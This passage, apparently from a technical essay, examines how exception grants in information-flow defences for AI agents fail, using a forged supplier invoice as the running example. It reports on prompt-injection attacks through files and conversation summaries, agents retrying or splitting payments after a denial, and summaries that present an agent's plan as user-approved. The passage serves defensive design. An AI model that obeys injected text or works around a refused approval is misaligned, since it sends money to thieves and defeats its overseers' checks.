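    if w in allowed: return w
    else:            return v  # still untrusted, so the payment check rejects it
```

A value outside the list comes back unchanged and still untrusted, so processing can continue. This adds a possible outcome, "not on the list", which raises the maximum information for 16 cost centres from 4 bits to about 4.1. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a formal bound for this construction.

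The same function can remove the file's choice of account altogether. If the clerk has typed the supplier's name, the program can look up that supplier and make its registered account the only permitted value:

```
s = find_supplier("Nordhafen Supplies")      # the name comes from the clerk
a = bounded_endorse(d.bank_account, [s.bank_account])
send_payment(to=a, amount=order.total)
```

If the number on the invoice matches, `a` is trusted and equals the number the company already had. If it doesn't match, the payment check blocks the call. The invoice can now prevent a payment, which is one bit of influence, but it can't determine where the money goes. If the program took the supplier's name from the invoice instead, the file would again determine which of 500 accounts receives the money.

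Garby and colleagues require the list of permitted values to be fixed in the program, because a list supplied at run time gives no fixed bound. An account number read from the ERP system is supplied at run time, so the protection depends on the supplier table, and the software should refuse to use a row that carries an untrusted label. When a supplier has just changed its bank, there is no number on file to match the new one against, so a person has to decide.

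### A second person

Tallam and Miller require multi-factor approval for actions in their red tier. Multi-factor authentication requires one person to give two kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a hardware key. This stops a thief who has stolen the manager's password, or an agent that controls the manager's browser session, from approving the action, but it doesn't make the manager any more likely to notice a forged account number.

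European payment law requires exact-call approval for remote electronic payments. Under Article 97 of Directive (EU) 2015/2366, authentication must be linked to a specific amount and a specific payee, so a code the customer generates for one payment doesn't work for another. Banks had to build this long before AI agents were used to pay invoices.

Approval by a second person guards against the first person being wrong or dishonest. David Clark and David Wilson set out the theory behind this in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security was mostly about preventing disclosure, while businesses worried more about fraud and error in their records. They based their rules on practices that accountants already used.

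Clark and Wilson's model divides data into constrained items, whose correctness the business depends on, and unconstrained items, such as keyboard input. Only certified programs may change constrained items, and only through well-formed transactions, which take the records from one valid state to another. A program that accepts an unconstrained item must either turn it into a valid constrained item or reject it, whatever its contents. In the terms used here, the invoice is unconstrained, the ERP record is constrained, and endorsement may happen only in the certified program.

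This is stricter than checking that an account number has the right format. The program has to produce a valid record for every possible invoice, including a forged one whose account number is correctly formatted. No program can do that from the invoice alone. It also needs the purchase order and the supplier table or, if those aren't enough, the result of someone's phone call.

The second part of the model is separation of duty. In Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, a different person does each of four jobs: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising the payment. A false invoice then fails to match the other records unless several employees conspire. The system enforces this with a list of which user may run which program on which data, and whoever certifies a program may not also run it. Each program must also write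 enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what happened.

An agent can undo this separation without breaking any individual permission. If the clerk's agent creates the order, confirms the delivery, records the invoice and requests the payment, one compromised program has done work meant for four people. For separation of duty, the agent and the clerk should therefore count as one party. The approver has to be someone else, using a screen the agent doesn't control, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the list of approvers.

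A second person adds little if both people look only at the same PDF, so the grant record above includes a check against information the company already had. This section does not cover how approvers go wrong even with good information.

The four kinds of grant differ in who decides and in how much that person or program knows at the time.

| Kind of grant | Who decides | When | What the decision fixes |
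|---|---|---|---|
| User confirmation, as in RTBAS | The user who gave the task | After the agent has read the file | The exact call |
| Endorsement in the plan, as in Randori | The planner, from the user's request | Before anyone opens the file | The field and the tool, but not the value |
| Small-domain endorsement, as in FIDES | A policy, automatically | After the quarantined model answers | A list of permitted values |
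| Second-person approval | Someone other than the requester | After the agent has read the file | The exact call and the evidence for it |

One invoice can use several kinds of endorsement. The cost centre can go through automatically, and a known account can pass by matching, but a second person should check a new account number. Automatic endorsements should still leave a log entry. Without one, a reviewer can't tell afterwards whether a value passed as an intended exception or slipped through a gap, which is an objection Garby and colleagues raise to FIDES.

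### Stopping an endorsement from being abused

An attacker who can't forge a grant may try to get the agent to make one for him. The first formal safeguard limits where an endorsement works. In the LLMbda calculus, the label of an endorsed value is:

```
label(endorse(target, v)) = pc ⊔ (integrity of target, confidentiality of v)
```

Because the result joins pc, the control-context label, an endorsement can never make a value more trusted than the decision to endorse it. Suppose a program contains this line:

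```
if "approved by head office" in d.note: account = endorse(d.bank_account)
```

The invoice's author decides whether the branch runs, so pc is untrusted inside it, and `account` stays untrusted. The same limit applies to code that a model writes after reading the invoice, so any `endorse` commands the attacker gets into that code have no effect.

The limit fails if an earlier endorsement marked the attacker's text as trusted. Code that a model writes from that text then runs with a trusted control-context label, so its own endorsements take effect. For example, the clerk might endorse an uploaded month-end procedure so that the agent will follow it. If an outsider had added a sentence to the procedure, that sentence could lead the agent to endorse the account numbers in every other file.

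Garby and colleagues close this gap by adding an endorsed bit to each label. Endorsing a value still makes it trusted but also sets the bit, and any value computed from it inherits the bit.

| Marks on the label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| None | Trusted, and never endorsed |
| Endorsed | Trusted because of an endorsement |
| Untrusted | Untrusted, and never endorsed |
| Untrusted and endorsed | A mixture of untrusted and endorsed data |

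A wrapper function then blocks any attempt to endorse a value that already has the bit, and the parser rejects generated code that uses the raw `endorse` command. In the month-end example, the agent's code depends on an endorsed file, so everything it computes has the bit, and the wrapper does not endorse the account numbers.

The wrapper has to stop the program when it finds the bit, because an ordinary `if` test would make the control context untrusted and disable every endorsement inside it. Each trust check in the system also has to accept endorsed values explicitly. The restriction would not affect Randori's banking tasks, because each plan endorses a value taken directly from a file, not one produced by an earlier endorsement. Garby and colleagues describe the bit as a working construction and do not yet have a mathematical definition of the property it enforces.

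In programming-language research, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers defined robust declassification in 2001, which means that an attacker must not be able to influence what a program declassifies. For example, if the clerk has arranged for the agent to send invoices to an auditor, a sentence in the `note` field must not be able to make the agent attach the company's price list as well.

Applied strictly, the rule also forbids useful behaviour. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The user wants this, but it violates robust declassification because the sender's email determines whether the calendar goes out. The program can satisfy the rule by first endorsing a yes-or-no test of whether the email is a meeting request.

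Ethan Cecchetti, Andrew Myers and Owen Arden added the counterpart for integrity, called transparent endorsement, in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (2017). This rule prevents a program from endorsing data that its supposed author couldn't read. In their example, a bidder in a sealed-bid auction submits "the other bid plus one" without seeing the other bid, and wins if the auctioneer's program accepts this as a genuine bid. They call information flow nonmalleable when a program obeys both transparent endorsement and robust declassification.

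An invoice could exploit the same weakness. Suppose it gives the price as "the maximum agreed with your purchasing department", and a quarantined model with access to the company's confidential price limit fills in the number. The supplier would then be paid the limit without ever having read it. The amount has both an untrusted label and a confidential one, and the combination should stop an approval system from endorsing it. A system that checked only integrity labels would treat it like any other uploaded amount.

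### What the LLMbda theorem protects

Endorsement deliberately weakens the integrity guarantee, and a badly designed `endorse` command could also weaken confidentiality, for example by returning a secret as public data. Garby and colleagues prove that their command does not weaken confidentiality, a result they call Insulated TIPNI (termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference).

The theorem compares two runs that start with the same public data, including the same invoice, and differ only in a secret. An outsider who can see all public results, trusted or not, must find the two runs compatible. This means that a single probability distribution exists that gives every visible outcome at least the probability it has in either run. If both runs always finish, the outsider sees exactly the same probabilities. If they sometimes stop early, an outcome's probability can differ between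 the runs, but these gaps, added up over all visible outcomes, have a limit:

```
sum of gaps  ≤  chance that run 1 fails to finish + chance that run 2 fails to finish
```

If the chances are 2% and 4%, the gaps add up to at most 6 percentage points. This limit holds for any invoice an attacker can write, no matter how often the program endorses it. Swapping the two halves of the label gives the matching result for declassification, which then can't cause untrusted data to count as trusted.

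What the theorem guarantees depends on which part of the label the designer lets `endorse` change. If `endorse` can change the whole label, the theorem holds but guarantees nothing, and if it can change none of it, `endorse` has no effect and the theorem reduces to ordinary noninterference. A sensible division lets `endorse` change the upload label but not the list of readers.

A plan with no endorsements keeps its integrity guarantee as well. Even if an attacker corrupted the planner, its program would still have to pass the payment tool's checks, as long as the developer labelled the sources correctly. Once a plan endorses the account number, the payment passes the check. The theorem doesn't cover whether the number belongs to the supplier, and it held in both runs in which Randori paid the attacker.

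## How exception grants fail

In both successful attacks on Randori, the exception worked as intended. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment file, so the planner endorsed it. The label checks then passed, and the money went to the attacker, who had replaced the file's contents.

### A valid grant for a false value

A flow rule decides based on labels and a destination. The genuine file and the replacement came through the same channel, so they had the same label, and the program sent both to the same tool. The rule therefore either allows both payments or blocks both. Garby and colleagues note that the agent would have to find the request suspicious from its meaning, which flow rules don't examine.

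The evidence is a little weaker than their claim that four separate systems have run into this limit. The payment case appears in two of the systems, Randori and CaMeL. In the other overlapping case, an agent quotes a hotel review word for word, as the user wanted, and the benchmark counts the quoted text as a successful attack. This happened to CaMeL and TACIT, and FIDES's developers discounted a similar case. Both the payment and review cases arise because the user asked for something an outsider wrote, but only the payment case puts 18,400 euros at risk.

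Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a more general limit. It applies to any system that decides whether to allow an action by reading text, when nothing but the text shows who wrote it:

```
P(allow | genuine record) - P(allow | forged record)  <=  TV(genuine, forged)
```

TV is the total variation distance between the text of genuine and forged records. It is 0 if the two look exactly alike and 1 if they never do. If the distance is 0.1, a system that allows 95% of genuine invoices must also allow at least 85% of forged ones. A thief who starts from a real invoice and changes only the account number brings the distance close to 0. A better model doesn't help, because the text lacks the information needed to tell forged invoices from genuine ones.

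The supplier table adds information that the thief didn't write, but it can't confirm that a supplier has really changed banks. To confirm that, the company has to authenticate the source of the new account number, as the manager does by telephone.

The payer's bank can make another independent check. Since October 2025, Regulation (EU) 2024/886 has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before the customer authorises a transfer. The bank then warns the customer if the account is in the thief's own name. But the thief may have registered a company with a similar name, and the customer can pay despite the warning. Business customers can also opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, as accounts departments often do. The agent must take the supplier's name from company records, because a forger can print whatever name matches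 his account.

This kind of fraud was a large business before agents existed. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints of business email compromise in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. These figures cover criminals who pose as executives as well as those who send false supplier invoices. In the best-known invoice case, Evaldas Rimasauskas posed as Quanta Computer, a hardware maker that supplied Google and Facebook, and obtained more than $120 million from the two companies between 2013 and 2015. He also gave banks forged contracts and letters to explain the transfers, and could have sent the same documents to an approver who asked him for evidence.

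### Grants that cover more than the approver meant

An approver usually has one action in mind, but the software may store permission for a whole class of actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

Users also write broad permissions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run any program. In the clerk's company, the equivalent would be a button marked "always allow uploaded bank details for this supplier". If a manager pressed it for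 a genuine change of bank, the next forged invoice in that supplier's name would go through.

A broad grant can also be used up before the action it was meant for. Suppose a supplier has two open invoices, for 18,400 and 2,150 euros, and the manager approves one payment to the new account, meaning the larger invoice but not naming it. If the agent pays the smaller invoice first, the rule then blocks the payment the manager meant to approve. Exact-call approval prevents this, and also prevents an injected call from using up the grant.

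When the software blocks an approved payment because its grant has already been used, it should alert someone and show which call used the grant. If the agent asks for a new grant instead, the manager will probably approve what looks like the same payment again, and nobody will check the first one.

A broad exception also limits what a security proof can guarantee. An injected instruction can make the calendar assistant from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* reveal the calendar even when nobody has requested a meeting. The paper's standard doesn't count this as a leak, because a genuine request would have obtained the same data. Likewise, if a company lets its agent pay any account that a supplier's email specifies, a forged email obtains only what the grant already allowed.

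### Grants that last too long

Approvals pile up because creating one saves time immediately and deleting one doesn't. Anthropic found that the share of users with a standing rule for shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users choose between approving one action and granting approval for a session or longer.

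Suppose the manager's grant for the new bank account has no end date. In December the supplier closes the account after discovering that a former employee had opened it, or moves to a third bank. The grant still allows payments to the old account. An expiry time limits the damage, but the grant should also end early if the facts behind it change, such as when someone edits the supplier's record or cancels the purchase order.

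An exception can fail because the software withdraws the permission too late. The relative-security paper compares three agents that can send email and give up that ability at different points. The first reads an untrusted email and then a secret before it gives up sending, so an instruction injected through the email can make it send the secret. The second gives up sending after reading the email but before reading the secret, and can still leak private data that was in its memory from the start. Only the third, which gives up sending before it opens the email, is secure for every injected call the paper considers. If the clerk's agent has a standing permission for the morning's payroll, for example, the software should remove it before the agent opens the first invoice.

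### When software summarises the agent's history

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long conversation nears the limit, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. In their November 2026 study, Fei and colleagues found that compaction can change what an agent has permission to do.

Fei and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that checks tool calls against rules written by a language model. In their version, the model writes new rules for each request and reads only the latest user message. When Claude Code and Codex compact a conversation, they insert the summary as a user message. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in the two products, the summary was where Progent looks for the user's request. A summary can contain text from the user, tools and an attacker,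 and the rule-writing model treats all of it as the user's words.

In one paper's opening example, a user asks a banking agent how much she spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because her question doesn't call for one. A summary then lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. The model uses this summary to write a rule that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

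The summary's description of the attacker's account strongly affects whether the rules name that account. When the summary used a word such as "suspicious" or "untrusted", 7 of 230 sets of rules (3%) named the account, compared with 349 of 536 (65%) when it used no such word. The newest models flagged almost every injected instruction but rarely flagged an account number presented as ordinary data, as in a forged invoice.

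The most worrying test for an accounts department involved a payee the user had already named. The user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and gave a different account number. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the month's rent. Rules written from the summary allowed a payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when GPT-4o wrote them, and in 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Rules written from the user's own messages never allowed it. In a further test, an agent working under the rules written from the summary paid the notice's account in 33 of 80 runs.

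Deleting the attacker's number from the summary doesn't always block the transfer, because the model may then write a rule that names no payee. Of 410 sets of banking rules written from summaries without the number, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer.

In Fei and colleagues' remedy, the agent reads the summary, while the rule-writing model reads only what the user wrote. Trusted code adds an authentication code to each user message on arrival and copies the messages word for word when the conversation is summarised. A second authentication code fixes their order, and a count reveals any that are missing. The count is needed because a later message may cancel an earlier one. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions.

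In 40 attacked runs with this remedy, no attack succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. These runs were replayed benchmark sessions, not live use. Fei and colleagues had also changed Progent to write new rules for each request, whereas its own integrations write them once per session. Writing the rules once keeps the summary out of them, but the agent then completed only 7 of 60 second tasks, compared with 41 of 60 with new rules for each request.

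An exception grant is riskier when it exists only in the conversation, because a model may change its meaning when summarizing. If a manager types "the new account is fine", the model could summarize this as "the manager approved the account on the invoice". By then the agent may be working on another invoice, and it could apply the approval to the wrong account. Storing the grant as a separate, authenticated record avoids most of this risk, because no model rewrites it.

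### Values that change after approval

If a grant refers to a value by name, the value can change between the approval and the payment. For example, if the manager approves a payment to "the account on file for supplier 2208", anyone who can edit the supplier record can redirect the money by changing the account before the payment is made.

In August 2025, the security group Check Point Research reported a flaw in how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, handled approvals. Once a user had approved a connection to an outside tool, Cursor stored the approval under the connection's name. Somebody with access to the project's shared settings could later change the command behind that name, and Cursor would run the new command without further approval. Since version 1.3, Cursor has required new approval after any change.

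The account number and file hash in the manager's grant prevent such substitutions only if the software checks them against the exact request to the bank, just before sending it. An earlier check misses any change that a later step introduces, such as a different currency or a misplaced decimal point.

The approver's screen can also show a different action from the one the software will take. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to sign each large transfer, and they signed this one. The thieves had altered the signers' web interface so that it displayed a routine transfer while the signers authorised a different operation. More signers wouldn't have helped if they had used the same interface. For a large payment, the approver should confirm the payee and the amount on a device that the agent's software doesn't control,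 such as the bank's own app.

### Grants that rest on other grants

Exceptions can fail even when each approval is sensible on its own, because each approver may rely on another to check the value. Suppose a purchasing manager lets the agent save the new account number in the supplier record, expecting the payments team to verify it. The payments team later sees the number in the company's own records and assumes that purchasing verified it. Both teams have given an approval, but nobody has called the supplier. Software can use the endorsed bit to detect that a value has been endorsed before, but the bit doesn't show the payments team what the first approver checked.

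Fei and colleagues measured a version of this with two requests. The user first asked what a document said. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to make the change the document described. The rules for the second request named the attacker's account or address in 55 of 80 cases when it appeared in the document as plain data, and in 9 of 79 when it appeared in an injected instruction. When the model wrote the rules from the user's messages alone, it never named the account or address. The user had given permission to read in the first request and permission to act in the second, and the summary combined the two.

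Evidence can also look independent when it isn't. An agent may copy the account number from a PDF invoice into a supplier record, a payment draft and an email to the purchasing manager. An approver who finds the same number in three places might take this as confirmation, even though all three copies came from the same invoice. Each grant should list the uploads and earlier grants that its evidence depends on, and the software should count all copies of one upload as a single source. A call to the supplier for an earlier grant can support a later one if the record states what the supplier confirmed and when.

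### Requests that the agent writes

Letting the agent write exception requests can have nearly the same effect as letting it approve them. Someone forging an invoice could write in the `note` field that the supplier's finance director had confirmed the new account by telephone. If the agent summarises the invoice for the manager, the request may read "Supplier confirmed new bank details by telephone", and the manager would then be judging the request on evidence the forger supplied.

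Tallam and Miller describe a related problem with an agent's output. In their example, a PDF contains an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The agent repeats the instruction in its summary, and a person follows it. They suggest scanning each output for suspicious addresses and instructions, but such a scan would find little to flag in a polite sentence about a telephone call.

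Software can also treat an agent's words as a person's. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a second agent, the first agent's instructions arrive as a user message. Fei and colleagues also cite a Codex user's report of a summary that wrongly presented the agent's own plan as authorised by the user. They tested Codex's automatic reviewer, which checks calls with side effects, on session files they had altered to include a false claim that the user wanted the next payment to go to the attacker. An older version approved 5 of 33 such calls. The version in use since 15 October 2026, which attributes summaries to the agent, approved none.

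*Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents by design look for another way to complete a task after a user denies permission. An agent may therefore reword the request and send it again, or split one payment into two that each fall below the manager's limit.

Ordinary code should write the request from the stored records, using a fixed template. If the company includes the agent's explanation, the screen should mark it as unverified and place it below the facts. The software should also recognise a repeated request by its payee, amount and source file, whatever the wording, and show the manager the earlier refusal.

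### How carefully people approve

Most of these remedies depend on a person noticing something, and research on security warnings gives reasons to doubt that people will. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users ignored about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's, so the design of a warning matters a good deal. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) used brain scans and found that visual processing of a warning dropped sharply the second time people saw it.

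Users of agents see many more such prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence of careless approval, since most of the commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more telling.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic mode the default. The testers had no code of their own to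 lose, so people may refuse more often in real work. Even so, the low rate is discouraging, because a forged account number is harder to notice than an obviously dangerous command.

A survey of software developers suggests that care in one task doesn't carry over to approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The survey can't explain why, but it gives little support to the idea that warning staff about fraud will be enough to prevent careless approvals.

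Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality directly. They think habit is the likelier explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less.

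Approvers may also miss an attack that is in plain view. In a small study, researchers inserted instructions to an agent into README files, the introductory documents of software projects. They asked 15 people from a European university to read three files each and mark any sentences that needed clarifying or removing. None identified the inserted instructions as suspicious, and in 40% of the 45 responses, the readers objected only to grammar or awkward phrasing. The researchers had deliberately not mentioned security, so the result shows what people notice while doing something else. A manager who opens an invoice to check the total is in much the same position. With only 15 participants, however, the true detection rate could still be nearly one in five.

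Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts, and some skipped review when short of time. The study warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust. A system that learned from the manager's past approvals to stop prompting would make this mistake.

### What the approver needs to see

The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of its 290 incidents. In 80 of them, users had switched prompts off or otherwise let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Similarly, a request to approve `send_payment(to=v-0031, amount=v-0032)` wouldn't tell the user who would be paid or how much.

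For the clerk's invoice, a better request might look like this:

```
Action        Pay 18,400.00 EUR. The company cannot reverse this.
Pay to        DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00
On file       DE12 5001 0517 0648 4898 90   last paid 2 September 2026
Difference    New account at a different bank
Source        invoice.pdf, page 1   [picture of the passage]
              uploaded by clerk-17, author unknown
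Amount        Equals purchase order 7731
To approve    Ring Nordhafen Supplies on the number held since 2023
              Person spoken to: ________   Number confirmed: ________
```

The request shows the full account number, because a shortened one could hide a changed digit. The number on file appears below it, so the manager can compare the two without opening another program. The picture shows the passage as it appears on the page. If the parser extracted the number from text that isn't visible in the picture, the request should include a warning, since hidden text in an invoice is itself a reason to refuse.

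The first line shows whether the company can reverse the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. The manager can't complete the last lines just by pressing a button. A dishonest or hurried manager could still invent a name, but the log would then contain a false statement that an auditor could check with the supplier. None of the studies above tested people on forged account numbers, so it is unknown how much a screen like this would improve detection.

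### A thousand requests

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the approver. Suppose a company handles 1,000 exception requests in a year, each for a payment of 18,400 euros, and two of them are fraudulent. The detection rate is the chance that the approver refuses a given fraudulent request. If the two frauds are independent, the results are:

| Detection rate | Frauds paid, on average | Average loss in euros | Chance of paying at least one |
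|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.90 | 34,960 | 99.8% |
| 14% | 1.72 | 31,648 | 98.0% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 18,400 | 75.0% |
| 90% | 0.20 | 3,680 | 19.0% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 368 | 2.0% |

The first two rates are close to those in Anthropic's test. At 14%, approval saves the company about 5,000 euros a year compared with paying every request, but that may not cover the cost of the manager's time. An approver who never refuses anything is right 998 times out of 1,000, so the company can't judge its approvals by how often they turn out well.

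Refusals also cause problems. If the manager wrongly refuses 3% of the genuine requests and catches half of the frauds, she refuses about 31 requests, of which one is fraudulent. After twenty or thirty mistaken refusals and complaints from the suppliers, she has good reason to become less strict.

Raising the share of frauds among the requests a manager reviews helps more than urging the manager to concentrate. Suppose two of 1,000 requests are fraudulent, and the software clears 950 because both the account number and the amount match company records. If both frauds involve a new account, they are among the remaining 50, so the manager sees one fraud in 25 requests instead of one in 500. A manager who could spend one minute on each of 1,000 requests can spend 20 minutes on each of 50, enough to phone the supplier.

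### When exceptions become routine

Hospitals have long experience with overrides, because a doctor in an emergency can't wait for someone to grant access to a patient's record. Many record systems have a "break the glass" mechanism, which lets staff authorise their own access and logs it. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports a Norwegian study which found that staff had used self-authorisation to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and that about 45% of users had done so.

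The figures appear to come from an audit of access logs that Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg published in 2006. They concluded that staff used the mechanism too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The ordinary access rules probably didn't fit the work, because patients move between wards and specialists are called in at short notice, so the heavy use needn't mean that staff were prying. But when staff have used an override on half of the records, the log does little to help an auditor find the few improper overrides.

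An accounts department could end up in the same position within weeks. If the upload rule blocks every invoice, as it does when the planner copies each value from the PDF, every payment needs a grant. The remedy is to review the grants by type and change the rule when a type keeps recurring. If most are for known suppliers whose account numbers match, automatic matching should replace those grants. The company could then set a monthly limit on the remaining grants and treat exceeding it as a sign that either the rule or the approvals need attention.

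### Refused exceptions and retyped values

The failures so far have come from granting exceptions too easily, but there is also a serious case against refusing them. If the software blocks a payment, the clerk still has to pay the supplier. She can copy the account number from the PDF into her next message, where the agent trusts it because it came from the user, or she can log in to the bank and make the payment without the agent. Either way, the upload label is lost, and no log shows that anyone decided to remove it. If the invoice was forged, the company pays the thief and has no record of an exception to explain how it happened.

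A defence based on the user's own words doesn't prevent this. Fei and colleagues' threat model counts text the user pastes into a message as the user's own. If the user retypes only an account number instead of letting the agent use the file directly, any hidden instructions are left out, but the number itself may still be false.

The evidence that staff would respond this way is indirect but fairly strong. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. It also says the payroll company Gusto adopted the automatic mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks. The override available to the Norwegian hospital staff, by contrast, left a log.

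The risk that people will retype a value to remove its label is a good reason to make grants quick to obtain, but not to approve them without a check. If a grant takes two days and retyping takes ten seconds, people will retype. If the manager can ring the supplier and approve the payment within the hour, most clerks have little reason to go around the rule. The software can also compare what a clerk types with values from recent uploads. If an account number matches one in a PDF the clerk uploaded that morning, it should get the upload label back, with a note that the clerk typed it. This check would occasionally label a number that the clerk took from a reliable source, and it can't detect a payment made outside the agent.

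The company can cover that route with a rule in the payment system that accepts only accounts from the verified supplier table, whether the agent copied the number or a person retyped it. The clerk would then have to get the new account added to the table, and the approval process for supplier records would require someone to phone the supplier.
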